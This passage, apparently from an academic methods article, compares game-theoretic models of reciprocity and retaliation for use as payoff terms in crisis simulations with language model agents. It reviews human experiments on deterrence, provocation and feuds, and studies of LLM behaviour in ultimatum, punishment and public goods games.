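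These beliefs can support more than one equilibrium. In the coercion game, let β be 3 for both sides, and let each side expect a partnership and know that the other does too. The offer and the acceptance both have a kindness of 0.5. The weak side gets 2 + 3 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 by accepting and 3 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.75 by resisting, so it accepts. The strong side likewise gets 4.25 by offering and 3.75 by pressing, so it makes the offer.

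Now suppose both sides expect deadlock. The weak side gets 0 by resisting and −0.5 by accepting. The strong side, which regards resistance as hostile, gets −1.5 by pressing and −5.5 by offering. Neither gains by switching, so deadlock is also an equilibrium. Press and accept, the only equilibrium when both sides cared only about material payoffs, is no longer one.

One run of a simulation could therefore end in partnership and another in deadlock, even though the agents have identical weights. As with a conditional norm cost, researchers would have to ask each agent what it expects, but here they would also have to ask what it thinks the other agent expects.

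Rabin's model also makes retaliation less likely as the stakes rise. Kindness always lies between −1 and 0.5, so if every payoff were ten times larger, the weak side would resist only with a β above 20. Rabin thinks this is realistic, since most people who would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar would accept $1 million out of $10 million. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the smallest acceptable share is the same at any stakes. They cite an experiment by Cameron in Indonesia, where the usual pattern of offers and refusals persisted with three months' income at stake. This is some evidence that retaliation doesn't decline rapidly as the stakes rise, but we can infer little from it about a government that might lose territory or start a war.

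A larger problem for crisis simulations is that Rabin's model covers only two players who move at the same time. Fehr and Schmidt apply it to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The model then allows an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates even after the first defects, but not one in which the second cooperates only if the first does. In experiments, second players cooperate in response to cooperation but not after defection.

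Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, solve this by having players update their beliefs after every move and choose what is best from that point on. If a state withdraws a threat, its opponent can then reconsider how hostile the state is. Kindness is still difficult to define. After Isoni and Sugden found a flaw in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's definition, the pair revised it slightly in *Modelling Kindness* (2018) to remove the problem.

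### Combining outcomes and intentions

Falk and Fischbacher's model includes both motives. Written with β for their reciprocity weight, the payoff at a single decision is

u = x_own + β·θ·(gap)·(change in the other's payoff)

The gap is the player's own payoff minus the other's, as the player thinks the other intended it. When the player is behind, the gap is negative, so the player gains by reducing the other's payoff. The factor θ is 1 if the other player had a real alternative. Otherwise it equals ε, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the player cares about the outcome alone. The player reacts only to intentions when ε is 0 and ignores them when ε is 1. In a longer game, the model adds up these terms over all the player's decisions.

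For an 8/2 offer with the total scaled to 1, the intended gap is −0.6p, where p is the probability the proposer assigned to acceptance. When the alternative was 5/5, θ is 1 and accepting gives the responder 0.2 − β × 0.6p × 0.8 more utility than refusing. The more confidently the proposer expected acceptance, the more unkind the offer was and the more the responder wants to refuse. In equilibrium the proposer's expectation is correct. If β is above 5/12, the responder is indifferent and accepts with probability 5/(12β). Otherwise the responder always accepts.

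In the fuller version of the model, 2/8 doesn't count as a real alternative because it would have put the proposer behind. When it was the only alternative, the acceptance probability therefore rises to 5/(12εβ). The acceptance rates in the 2003 experiment, 56% and 73%, would imply a β of about 0.74 and an ε of about 0.77 if all the responders were identical. They were surely not identical, so these numbers only illustrate how the experiment separates the two motives, which it could not have done with a single refusal rate.

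Charness and Rabin (2002) avoid beliefs altogether. In their model, a player puts a weight w on the other's payoff and 1 − w on its own:

u = (1 − w)·x_own + w·x_other

The weight w has one value when the player is ahead and another when it is behind, and it falls by a fixed amount if the other player has misbehaved. When the weak side is under pressure, accepting is worth 1 + 2w to it and resisting is worth 0, so it resists if w is below −0.5. If w is normally 0.1 when the weak side is behind, misbehaviour has to lower w by more than 0.6 for the weak side to resist.

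This is easier to estimate because a researcher can code misbehaviour as a yes or no from the record of the game, without asking what anyone believed. But someone has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, and that depends on which norm the players accept.

Capraro and colleagues report how well different versions of this payoff function fitted Charness and Rabin's dictator-game data. Pure self-interest accounted for 68% of the choices, inequality aversion for 75%, and concern for both players' payoffs for 97%. This suggests that an unprovoked actor may care more about total gains than about inequality. The results provide little evidence about retaliation, because a dictator has no earlier offence to punish.

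### The shortcut used in simulations

Simulations with language model agents need a term that a program can calculate after each move. Adl and Williams use

β·κ·Δx_other

where Δx_other is how much the action under consideration changes the other side's payoff. The kindness term κ comes from the other side's most recent action. It is +1 if that action was cooperative, −1 if it was escalatory and 0 if it was neutral. Because the program knows κ before the agent chooses, the term needs no beliefs, and β simply multiplies a known number.

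The signs are easy to get wrong, so the table shows what the term adds to an actor's payoff when that actor raises or lowers the other side's payoff by one point.

| The other side's last action | κ | Helping it by 1 adds | Harming it by 1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | +1 | β | −β |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalatory | −1 | −β | β |

After an opponent escalates, κ is negative. If the actor responds with harm, Δx_other is also negative, so the product of the two is positive and a positive β rewards retaliation. A negative β penalizes retaliation and rewards helping a hostile opponent, although Adl and Williams describe it as a tendency to punish. Before running a simulation, a modeller can check the code by entering one hostile move and one harmful reply and confirming that a larger β makes the reply more attractive.

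In the coercion game, suppose the strong side has just applied pressure and the material weight α is 1. Accepting gives the weak side 1 and the strong side 3, so the weak side values accepting at 1 − 3β and resisting at 0. It therefore resists when β exceeds one third.

The models need very different weights to produce this one refusal.

| Model | The weak side resists pressure when |
|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | The envy weight is above 0.5 |
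| Rabin, with β added | β is above 2 |
| Falk and Fischbacher, if the strong side moves first | β is above 1/6, and then only some of the time |
| Charness and Rabin | The weight on the other's payoff is below −0.5 |
| κ shortcut | β is above 1/3 |

An agent with a β of 0.5 therefore resists under the shortcut but submits under Rabin's model. As with δ, researchers can compare weights only when the formula and payoffs are the same.

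### What the shortcut loses

The shortcut ignores what else the other side could have done, so it gives economic pressure a κ of −1 whether the state could have negotiated or had only harsher measures available. Falk and Fischbacher's ratings give a rough idea of how much this matters. If an 8/2 offer chosen from every possible split counts as −1, the same offer counts as about −0.44 when the proposer had no choice and −0.13 when every other option was worse. A modeller could multiply κ by their factor θ, set to a value below 1 whenever no milder action was available. This only has an effect if the available actions vary between scenarios or rounds.

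Accidents cause a similar problem. If a patrol boat drifts across a border in a storm, the program may record an incursion and set κ to −1, although people retaliate less when nobody intended the harm. The scenario can include a flag for whether the action was deliberate, but in a real crisis the target often doesn't know. It may be better to give the target a probability that the action was deliberate. If that probability is 40%, and the target would score a deliberate incursion at −1 and an accidental one at −0.4, κ is −0.64.

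An excuse works by changing that probability. A government may say that a local commander acted without orders, or that a treaty required it to act, and the other side may or may not believe it. If κ depends only on the type of action, it stays at −1 whether or not the excuse is believed. One remedy is to show the full exchange, including the excuse, to a separate copy of the model and ask it to rate the other side's last action from −1 to 1. The copy should be separate because an agent that has already decided to retaliate might rate the provocation as worse than it was.

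Such a rating can also reflect severity, which the three-valued κ doesn't. In Adl and Williams's simulation, an aggressive speech and a military build-up both count as escalatory, so both give a κ of −1 and justify the same retaliation.

The shortcut also uses only the last move. If a state has issued threats for four rounds and then makes one friendly offer, κ jumps to +1, and an agent with a positive β immediately gains from helping it. A simple alternative is a running score that keeps 70% of its previous value and adds 30% of the new κ. Starting from 0, four hostile moves bring the score to −0.76, and the friendly offer raises it only to −0.23, so the agent remains somewhat inclined to retaliate. The 70% is arbitrary, so a researcher should check whether the results hold for other values.

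An agent with a longer memory could also take the other side's character into account. In a model by Levine that Capraro and colleagues review, players are kinder to people they believe to be altruistic than to people they believe to be selfish or spiteful. Such an agent would respond differently to a tariff from a usually friendly neighbour than to the same tariff from a habitual aggressor.

Finally, the shortcut uses the same β for rewarding kindness and punishing hostility. Capraro and colleagues describe a large experiment by Chapman and colleagues in which eight standard measures of social behaviour fell into three almost unrelated groups (altruism, punishment and inequality aversion). This is a good reason to keep γ separate from β. It also suggests estimating β separately for rounds with positive and negative κ, since an agent that always returns favours may not always retaliate.

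## How norm costs and retaliation act together

The coercer's norm cost and the target's wish to retaliate belong in different payoff functions, so they affect each other only through what the two sides do and expect.

Suppose a coercer can either threaten a target or leave it alone. If it leaves the target alone, both get 0. If it makes the threat and the target yields, the coercer gains 3 and the target loses 1. If the target resists, both lose 2. A target that cared only about its material payoff would yield.

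### One threat under different norms

If the target values each point it takes from the coercer at β, resisting is worth −2 + 2β and yielding is worth −1, so the target resists when β exceeds 0.5. This calculation counts only the harm the target does. Under the κ shortcut, the 3 points the target hands over by yielding would also count against yielding, which would lower the cut-off to 0.2.

The coercer doesn't know the target's β. If β is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among possible targets, half of them yield and half resist, so the threat gains the coercer 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 points on average. Subtracting the norm cost leaves 0.5 − δ, so the coercer makes the threat only if δ is below 0.5. Under the shortcut's cut-off of 0.2, the threat would lose a point on average even before the norm cost, so the modeller should decide which cut-off to use before running any simulations.

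So far the two terms add up, since retaliation lowers the value of the threat from 3 to 0.5 and δ lowers it further. They interact if the target sees the threat as more hostile because it breaks a norm. If the breach doubles the perceived hostility, κ goes from −1 to −2, resisting is worth −2 + 4β, and the cut-off for β falls to 0.25. Three quarters of targets then resist, and the threat is worth −0.75 even to a coercer with a δ of zero, so the targets' response to the breach deters a coercer that gives the norm no weight.

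Norms can also constrain the target. Suppose resisting would break a treaty obligation, at a cost to the target of 0.5. Resisting is then worth −2.5 + 2β, the cut-off rises to 0.75, and the threat is worth 1.75 − δ. In this case, a target that respects rules is easier to coerce. If yielding breaks a norm instead, for example because the constitution forbids giving up territory, the same cost lowers the cut-off to 0.25.

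| What the norm does | The target resists when β is above | Value of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains only the coercer | 0.5 | 0.5 − δ |
| Also doubles the perceived hostility | 0.25 | −0.75 − δ |
| Makes resisting costly for the target | 0.75 | 1.75 − δ |
| Makes yielding costly for the target | 0.25 | −0.75 − δ |

Doubled hostility and a norm against yielding produce the same rate of resistance, so a researcher can't tell them apart from that rate alone. Distinguishing them requires a scenario that varies the legality of the threat separately from the target's own obligations.

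### Retaliation deters only those who expect it

β belongs to the victim, so it deters a violation only if the violator foresees the retaliation. If the coercer expects a share p of targets to resist, it values the threat at 3 − 5p − δ. It therefore makes the threat when p is below 60% if δ is 0, and when p is below 40% if δ is 1.

Now suppose a coercer with a δ of 0.25 expects half of all targets to resist, but three quarters do because the breach of the norm has doubled the hostility they perceive. The coercer expects to gain 0.25 on average but loses 1. The targets' desire for revenge has made a clash more likely without preventing any threats. A researcher can check for this mistake by asking the coercing agent how many targets it expects to resist and comparing the answer with how many do.

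The target also has to look ahead. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro stress in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, as Schelling did, that the target needs an assurance of restraint if it complies. Suppose the target believes that, if it yields, a second demand will take another point from it with probability q. It then expects to lose 1 + q by yielding, and it resists when β exceeds (1 − q)/2. The threat is worth 0.5 − 2.5q − δ to the coercer, so even a coercer with no norm cost stops profiting from it once q passes 20%. Breaking a norm may also raise q, since a state that has broken one promise may break the next. The target would then resist more without being any more vengeful.

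### When each side answers the other

The threat game ends after one reply. In a longer dispute, each reply can provoke another. Score every move for severity, with 0 for no hostile act, and let each side answer according to the rule

next severity = 1.2 × the other side's last severity − 3

The 1.2 represents retaliation, since each side wants to hit back a fifth harder than it was hit. The 3 represents the restraint imposed by the norm, and any result below 0 counts as 0. Lewis Fry Richardson used a related idea in his model of arms races, in which a country builds up its arms faster when its rival has more of them, but more slowly as the burden of its own arms grows.

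Each reply is a fifth further from 15 than the move it answers, so disputes that open below 15 die out and those that open above it grow. If a dispute opens at 10, the replies are 9, 7.8, 6.4, 4.6, 2.6 and 0.1, and then the dispute ends. If it opens at 20, the first three replies are 21, 22.2 and 23.6, and the ninth is above 40. If it opens at exactly 15, both sides keep replying with 15 indefinitely.

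Without the norm cost, every dispute would grow, however mild its start. With the norm cost, which takes 3 points off the severity of each reply, a dispute that opens at 14 ends, while one that opens at 16 grows more slowly, reaching about 21 after ten replies instead of 99. A researcher who averaged over many runs could miss this difference. If half the disputes open at 10 and half at 20, the average severity after nine replies is about 20, although half the disputes have ended and the others have doubled in severity.

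The threshold is the restraint divided by the amount by which the reaction exceeds 1, here 3/0.2, or 15. Raising the restraint from 3 to 4 raises the threshold to 20. Keeping the restraint at 3 and lowering the reaction from 1.2 to 1.1 raises it to 30, and if the reaction is 1 or below, every dispute dies out. The threshold is therefore very sensitive to the reaction. If the reaction is estimated at 1.1 with a margin of error of 0.1, the threshold could be as low as 15, or there could be none.

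Near the threshold, a small misunderstanding can make a dispute grow. For example, if one side makes a move of 14 and the other reads it as 16, the answer is 16.2. If only one side accepts the norm, a dispute it opens dies out only if the opening move is below about 6.8. One calm side can be enough to shrink a dispute. If one side answers at 0.8 times what it receives and the other at 1.2 times, each full exchange multiplies the severity by 0.96, even before any norm cost.

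All these numbers are invented, and real actors don't follow a fixed formula. But researchers can test whether disputes that start mildly and disputes that start severely end at very different levels of severity, as the rule predicts. They can run the same simulation from several opening moves and look at the outcome of each. Since a simulation usually has a most severe action, a growing dispute will appear as both agents repeatedly choosing that action.

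### Human evidence for deterrence

People who live where the police are weak or mistrusted often say that a reputation for aggression keeps them safe. Benard, Berg and Mize tested this claim in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, using two experiments with about 200 students. The students played 35 rounds of a hawk-dove game, in which two players compete for 50 points and each can challenge or defer. If only one challenges, that player takes all 50. If both defer, they get 15 each. If both challenge, the winner gets 50 and the loser loses 100.

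In each round, players could also pay to arm themselves, which raised their chance of winning a fight with an unarmed partner from 50% to 75%. A computer program was really playing the partners, so the experimenters could control how each partner had behaved at the last meeting.

When arming cost 75 points, students challenged 46% of the time if the partner had challenged them at their last meeting and 58% if the partner had deferred. When it cost 10 points, the figures were 70% and 85%. A partner's earlier aggression therefore deterred challenges at both prices. At the middle price of 25 points, which both experiments included, a partner's earlier aggression made no significant difference. Students did not challenge aggressive partners significantly more than deferential ones at any price, although Benard and colleagues had predicted that cheap arms would lead to retaliation.

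The deterrence at the lowest price is less reassuring because further analysis by Benard and colleagues suggests that cheap arms mainly made students readier to attack partners who had deferred. In a simulation, a state that yields once may attract more threats for the same reason. Comparing how often others threaten it before and after it yields would show whether this happens.

Retaliation also risked a large loss of points. Each player loses an average of 25 points in a fight between equals, so anyone who expects a challenge does better to defer. Benard and colleagues think this potential loss may have discouraged retaliation, and that a game about points may not have aroused enough moral outrage.

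Outside the laboratory, a large body of observational research associates aggression with a higher risk of becoming a victim, though aggressive people may simply keep more dangerous company. People's ability to arm themselves probably explains some of the difference from laboratory results. In a dispute in Corsica in the 1850s, a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then a knife, but the larger man took both from him. The small man left, borrowed a rifle and came back to shoot his opponent. A crisis simulation that fixes each side's strength at the start leaves out this kind of response, so it may make aggression look like a better deterrent than it is.

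Revenge deters best when others believe the victim will take it even at a loss. Otto's *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* links that belief to honour, a moral system in which victims lose standing unless they respond. The Pashtun code, for example, requires violent revenge as a deterrent to dishonesty. In the threat game, honour reduces the victim's payoff from yielding. This lowers the cut-off to 0.25, so the threat is not worth making for any coercer that knows the victim is bound by honour.

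Otto's model predicts that people rely more on revenge where they hold honour beliefs and plan for the long term, and less where they depend heavily on reciprocal relationships. Data on 128 preindustrial societies and 272 present-day regions in 46 countries support the model. These data concern where people rely on revenge and don't measure how many offences it prevents.

### Human evidence for provocation

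Attacks meant to break a country's resolve often seem to strengthen it. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 turned American opinion in favour of war, and the September 11 attacks were followed by two American invasions. But countries attack each other when they are already in conflict, so it is hard to know from history how much of the later resolve the attack caused.

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, addressed this with a survey experiment on 1,761 Americans. Everyone read about a tense dispute with China over American military operations in the East China Sea, and some also read about one of four incidents. All the respondents then said how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

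| Incident | Share willing to use force |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| China shoots down an American plane and the pilot dies | 64% |
| A Chinese plane makes dangerous passes and nearly hits an American one | 46% |
| The same passes end in a collision and the American pilot dies | 58% |
| An American pilot dies in a storm | No significant change from no incident |

The attack also raised the share of respondents willing to accept at least a low risk of war from 42% to 58%. These effects were six to ten times as large as that of telling them the United States had a military advantage in the area instead of a disadvantage.

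An attack can reveal that an opponent is more aggressive than people thought, so they could have good reason to become more resolute even if they don't want revenge. Respondents judged China's intentions more harshly after the attack. The collision is better evidence of provocation than the attack because the Chinese pilot flies the same way in the near miss, and only chance decides whether the planes touch. Respondents judged China's intentions about the same in both cases, yet support for force was 12 points higher after the collision. The increases in tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war were not statistically significant.

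A κ that depends only on the type of action would be the same for the near miss and the collision. This experiment suggests that κ should also depend on the harm, but only when a hostile act causes it, since the storm had no effect. A modeller could start with −0.5 for the near miss, −1 for the collision and 0 for the storm, then check how much the results depend on those numbers.

These percentages are not a direct measure of β. Dafoe and colleagues explain provocation by concern for reputation and honour. Standing firm to protect a reputation belongs in the material payoff and avenging an insult belongs in β, but they consider the two motives very hard to separate. The attack and the collision made respondents care more about punishing China, but across the whole sample punishment ranked last of six considerations, well behind avoiding a war. The respondents were also members of the public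 answering a hypothetical question, not leaders who would have to give the order.

Leaders sometimes hold back from retaliating. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet side shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, but President Kennedy resisted pressure from his commanders to strike back and offered a deal that Khrushchev accepted. Dafoe and colleagues also describe costly public apologies that reduced tension, including those after the Dogger Bank incident of 1904 and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Under the reaction rule, an apology worth 2 points would end a dispute at 16 but only slow one at 30.

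A leader's public statements can also make restraint harder. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, using evidence from China, that leaders who publicly denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act toughly. A simulated government that retaliates after such a speech may be avoiding the cost of contradicting itself, and that cost belongs in the commitment weight η. Comparing its choices with and without the earlier speech would help separate η from β.

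Provocation also complicates the usual advice to make threats credible. *Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) models bargaining in which the signals a challenger uses to show resolve also increase the target's resolve. In the threat game, if the coercer raises the target's cost of resisting from 2 to 3, every target yields. But if the harsher threat also doubles the perceived hostility, resisting is worth −3 + 4β, so the cut-off returns to 0.5 and no more targets yield than before.

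### Feuds and counter-punishment

Economists study chains of retaliation with public goods games. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) uses a version in which four players each get 20 units and decide how many to put into a common project. Each unit contributed pays 0.4 to every player, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Players can then pay to reduce each other's earnings, which in many experiments makes free riders contribute more. Nikiforakis added a final stage in which players who had been punished could pay to punish those who punished them.

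When players met new partners in every round, punishment raised the average contribution from 6.9 to 10.4 units if punished players could not retaliate, but only from 3.6 to 3.8 if they could. The sample was small, but the published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports the same problem. Cooperators punished free riders less when the free riders could hit back, and groups earned less than they did without punishment. Here, expected retaliation deterred the people enforcing the norm. Similarly, a coercer known to be vengeful might discourage other states from imposing sanctions in a crisis simulation.

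In the 2004 experiment with new partners, players retaliated against only about a quarter of the 136 punishments. Just over half of these replies matched the punishment received and 13% were harsher, so fewer than 4% of punishments led to a more severe reply. This is far from the reaction rule's typical reaction of 1.2. But the game allowed only one reply, and players couldn't retaliate against a particular person in the next round.

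Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, removed both limits. They put 120 students into fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. Ten groups had no punishment, and ten had one chance per round to punish anonymously. In the last ten groups, players kept the same identifying number throughout, and each round had repeated punishment stages until nobody punished or nobody could. Each unit spent on punishment took three from the victim.

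| Rules | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings in the last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.2 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous chance to punish | 13.5 | 27.7 |
| Repeated punishment and revenge | 12.6 | 24.3 |

Contributions were about as high with revenge as without it, but the gain in earnings over having no punishment was no longer statistically significant. Most of the heavy punishment came from two of the ten groups, which fell into long feuds. The reaction rule predicts this kind of split, with most disputes dying out and a few escalating. Two groups are too few to establish a threshold, though, and they may have had more vengeful members.

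People also anticipate feuds. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, found that participants recognised the danger and chose strategies that kept feuds from breaking out. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied groups in which punishment affects how much members can contribute later. Groups whose high contributors punished too readily tended to fall into wasteful retaliation, while even groups that cooperated poorly at first did well when members punished more patiently. A fixed reaction rule leaves out this foresight, so it probably overstates how often people let a dispute grow.

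Feuds are more likely when people disagree about which rule to follow. In *Normative conflicts and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening gave group members unequal benefits from a common project, so that more than one rule for contributing seemed reasonable. Punishment became much more likely to start a feud, and the cost of feuding offset the gains from cooperation.

Disagreement about a norm can even cause a clash when nobody is hostile. In the model of Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012), in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, two people divide a sum they earned together, and each values a share x at

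x − k·max(N − x, 0)

where N is the share the person's norm prescribes and k is the strength of the commitment to it. Suppose the responder earned 80% of the money and believes in sharing by effort, while the proposer believes in equal shares. If k is 4 for both, the responder refuses anything below 64%, and the proposer would rather have no deal than give away more than 60%. No division satisfies both. If k is 1, the responder accepts 40% and they can easily agree. There is no β in this model, so the stronger norm cost alone causes the breakdown.

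Winter and colleagues tested the model with 92 students in Leipzig, who earned the money by answering a quiz and then stated what they would offer and accept for every possible contribution by the other player. Matching these answers produced refusals in 39% of pairs with different norms and 32% of pairs with the same norm, a modest gap. Refusals rose more with the difference in contributions, from 25% when both players had contributed equally to 55% when one had contributed nearly everything. Raising δ for both sides of a simulated dispute can therefore lead to more conflict if their role prompts give them different ideas of what is fair.

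The opportunity to talk may matter more for cooperation than the opportunity to retaliate. In the experiments reported in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, players who kept the same identity throughout contributed and earned more when they could communicate, whether or not they could punish those who had punished them. Allowing this counter-punishment did not lower cooperation compared with earlier results. A simulation that gives its agents sanctions and threats but no way to send messages may therefore produce more feuding than would occur among people in the same dispute.

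## Testing language model agents in simple games first

Suppose two agents in a crisis simulation answer each other's sanctions with harsher ones until one of them orders an attack. They may have been retaliating, but each may also have expected further demands, treated "defend your country's interests" in its role prompt as an instruction to be tough, or had no milder action to choose from. A crisis simulation involves too many factors at once to tell these explanations apart.

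In a single ultimatum game, the responder has no later demands to deter by rejecting a low offer. If a model given the same role prompt as in the crisis simulation accepts every insulting offer, a general willingness to retaliate is a poor explanation for the escalation. The builder then has to find another explanation or show that something in the crisis brings out retaliation that the ultimatum game doesn't.

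Small games are also cheap to run. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 51,906 trials with 25 models for $1,950. Researchers also already know roughly how people play these games.

### Which offers models refuse

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) had six models play both roles in the ultimatum game. As proposers, the models divided a sum that ranged from $10 to $10,000. As responders, they named the smallest share they would accept. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, against either a person or another AI, with 50 runs for each combination.

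| Model | Average share offered | Average smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller 32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |

People often refuse offers below 30%, so the first four models would accept many offers that people turn down. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a minimum acceptable offer of 10% corresponds to an envy weight of 0.125, and a minimum of 47% to a weight of about 7. The averages can be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, generally demanded at least half but accepted almost anything when it played for itself against another AI.

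The models' high offers are weak evidence of generosity or respect for a fairness norm, and better evidence of what the models expected from the responder. In their rationales, the models mostly treated refusal as the main danger and gave money away to avoid it. When advising a person who had $10 to divide, Mistral suggested keeping $1.

In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini) and collected 6,832 offers and 8,532 minimum shares. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, much as people do. They also demanded 11 to 26 percentage points more when they acted for a person. Gu thinks training on human feedback has led the models to behave as if they were human. The behaviour may also come from instructions that companies add to their consumer products, in which case a builder who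 uses the underlying model directly may not get the same results.

Stating a minimum acceptable offer is easier than rejecting an actual one. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) offered 17 open models €8 out of €40 and compared them with 4,166 people who had played the same game, about half of them as responders. Each prompt gave the model one of five personalities, ranging from considerate to ruthless. Overall, the models accepted 80% of the time and people 81%.

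This agreement is mostly a coincidence of averaging models that behaved very differently. One model accepted only 20% of the offers, while five accepted every offer whatever their personality. Acceptance was 69% for the most considerate personality and between 75% and 92% for the others, with no steady trend. The human comparison is unclear because the paper's results and conclusion conflict. In the results, acceptance falls by 76 percentage points from the least to the most selfish people, but the conclusion describes more selfish people as more willing to accept.

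Changing the models' personality from considerate to ruthless cut the share of their proposals that were equal splits from 91% to 17%, but had only a weak and uneven effect on refusals. A role prompt that makes a state more exploitative may therefore do little to make it more vengeful.

Other researchers have fitted Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt weights to models' choices. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, first checked whether nine models could work out both players' payoffs, and six could. The fitted guilt weights were generally higher than people's and the envy weights lower. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Gemma-7B, with an envy weight of 0.45 and a guilt weight of 0.54. They give human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt, so Gemma-7B, unlike people, gave more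 weight to guilt than to envy.

Gemma's envy and guilt weights both need careful interpretation. Corazzini and colleagues report that the model accepted any positive offer, in games with up to 10 units to divide. If e is the envy weight, a responder who takes 1 unit while the proposer keeps 9 gets a utility of 1 − 8e. Rejecting the offer gives 0, so a model that accepts it can't have an envy weight above 0.125. The published 0.45 is best read as an upper bound. The guilt weight is estimated from the size of the offers, but a proposer who fears refusal will offer nearly half even without guilt. A dictator game would separate guilt from fear of refusal, because the other player can't refuse.

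### Paying to punish

A model that accepts low offers may still punish when it has a more direct way to do so. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with 100 runs per game. In one game, the model had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back. In another, it saw one player take points from a second player who could do nothing about it. In both, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. Three of the models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

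| Model | Smallest offer accepted | Punished own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 8% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 22% | 79% | 100% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash would accept 9% of the money in the ultimatum game, yet it always punished the partner who gave nothing. No single β fits both choices, because under the κ shortcut, giving up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner is worthwhile only if β is above 0.2, and a responder with that β should refuse any offer below about 17%. A builder who ran only the ultimatum game would have concluded that this model doesn't retaliate.

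GPT-4o rarely punished a partner who failed to give it points, but almost always punished a player who took points from someone else. Taking points is a clearer offence than failing to give them, which may explain part of the difference. But nobody had harmed the model in the second game, so β can't explain why it punished. It seems to have been enforcing a norm on others, which δ doesn't cover either. In a crisis simulation, such a model might act against an aggressor much more readily when it plays the victim's ally than when it plays the victim.

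*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared third-party punishment by 4,068 model agents and 1,159 adults. The agents came from four models, each run 1,017 times with the age, gender and psychological test scores of a different human participant, so the comparison covers only four models despite its size. Each agent and adult saw one player divide 30 points with another, with splits ranging from 15:15 to 20:10, and could then give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings.

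People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more than people did, and their punishment rate jumped when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high for more unequal splits. Cost also affected their punishment less. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, while the reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, behaved more like people.

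A payoff function that multiplies β by the harm done would fit these models badly because it predicts a response that grows gradually with the harm. An agent with this kind of threshold may answer a minor incursion as harshly as a major one. Wu and colleagues also found that both people and models punished more when asked to rate their feelings before deciding, and that the increase was larger in three of the four models than in people. A crisis simulation that asks agents to describe their reaction before they act could therefore cause some of the retaliation it records.

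Models look much less punitive when they can also reward. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to reward another agent with one token or fine it three.

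In the human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that the study adapted, people fined one another 1.66 times for every reward. The highest ratio for any model was 0.88, in a single run of o3-mini, and GPT-4o's rounded to zero. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about as much as people did (18.7 tokens versus 18.3) but issued only about one fine for every 17 rewards. o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and often contributed little or nothing.

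The prices may explain some of this. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a fine takes four tokens from the group in total, so a model that aims for high total earnings should prefer rewards. If a crisis simulation offers sanctions and threats but no inducements, agents that would rather reward cooperation can only choose how severely to punish.

Punishment can also support cooperation between players who will never meet again. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donor game, in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No pair meets twice, so agents can't retaliate directly, but the donor can see how the recipient treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive, and new agents see the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

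Over ten such generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. When agents could pay to punish, only the Claude groups used the option to raise their earnings further. The ranking is of little use now, because the models date from 2024 and results varied considerably between runs of the same model. But the experiment shows that adding a sanction to a simulation can help one model's groups without helping another's.

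### Retaliation over repeated rounds

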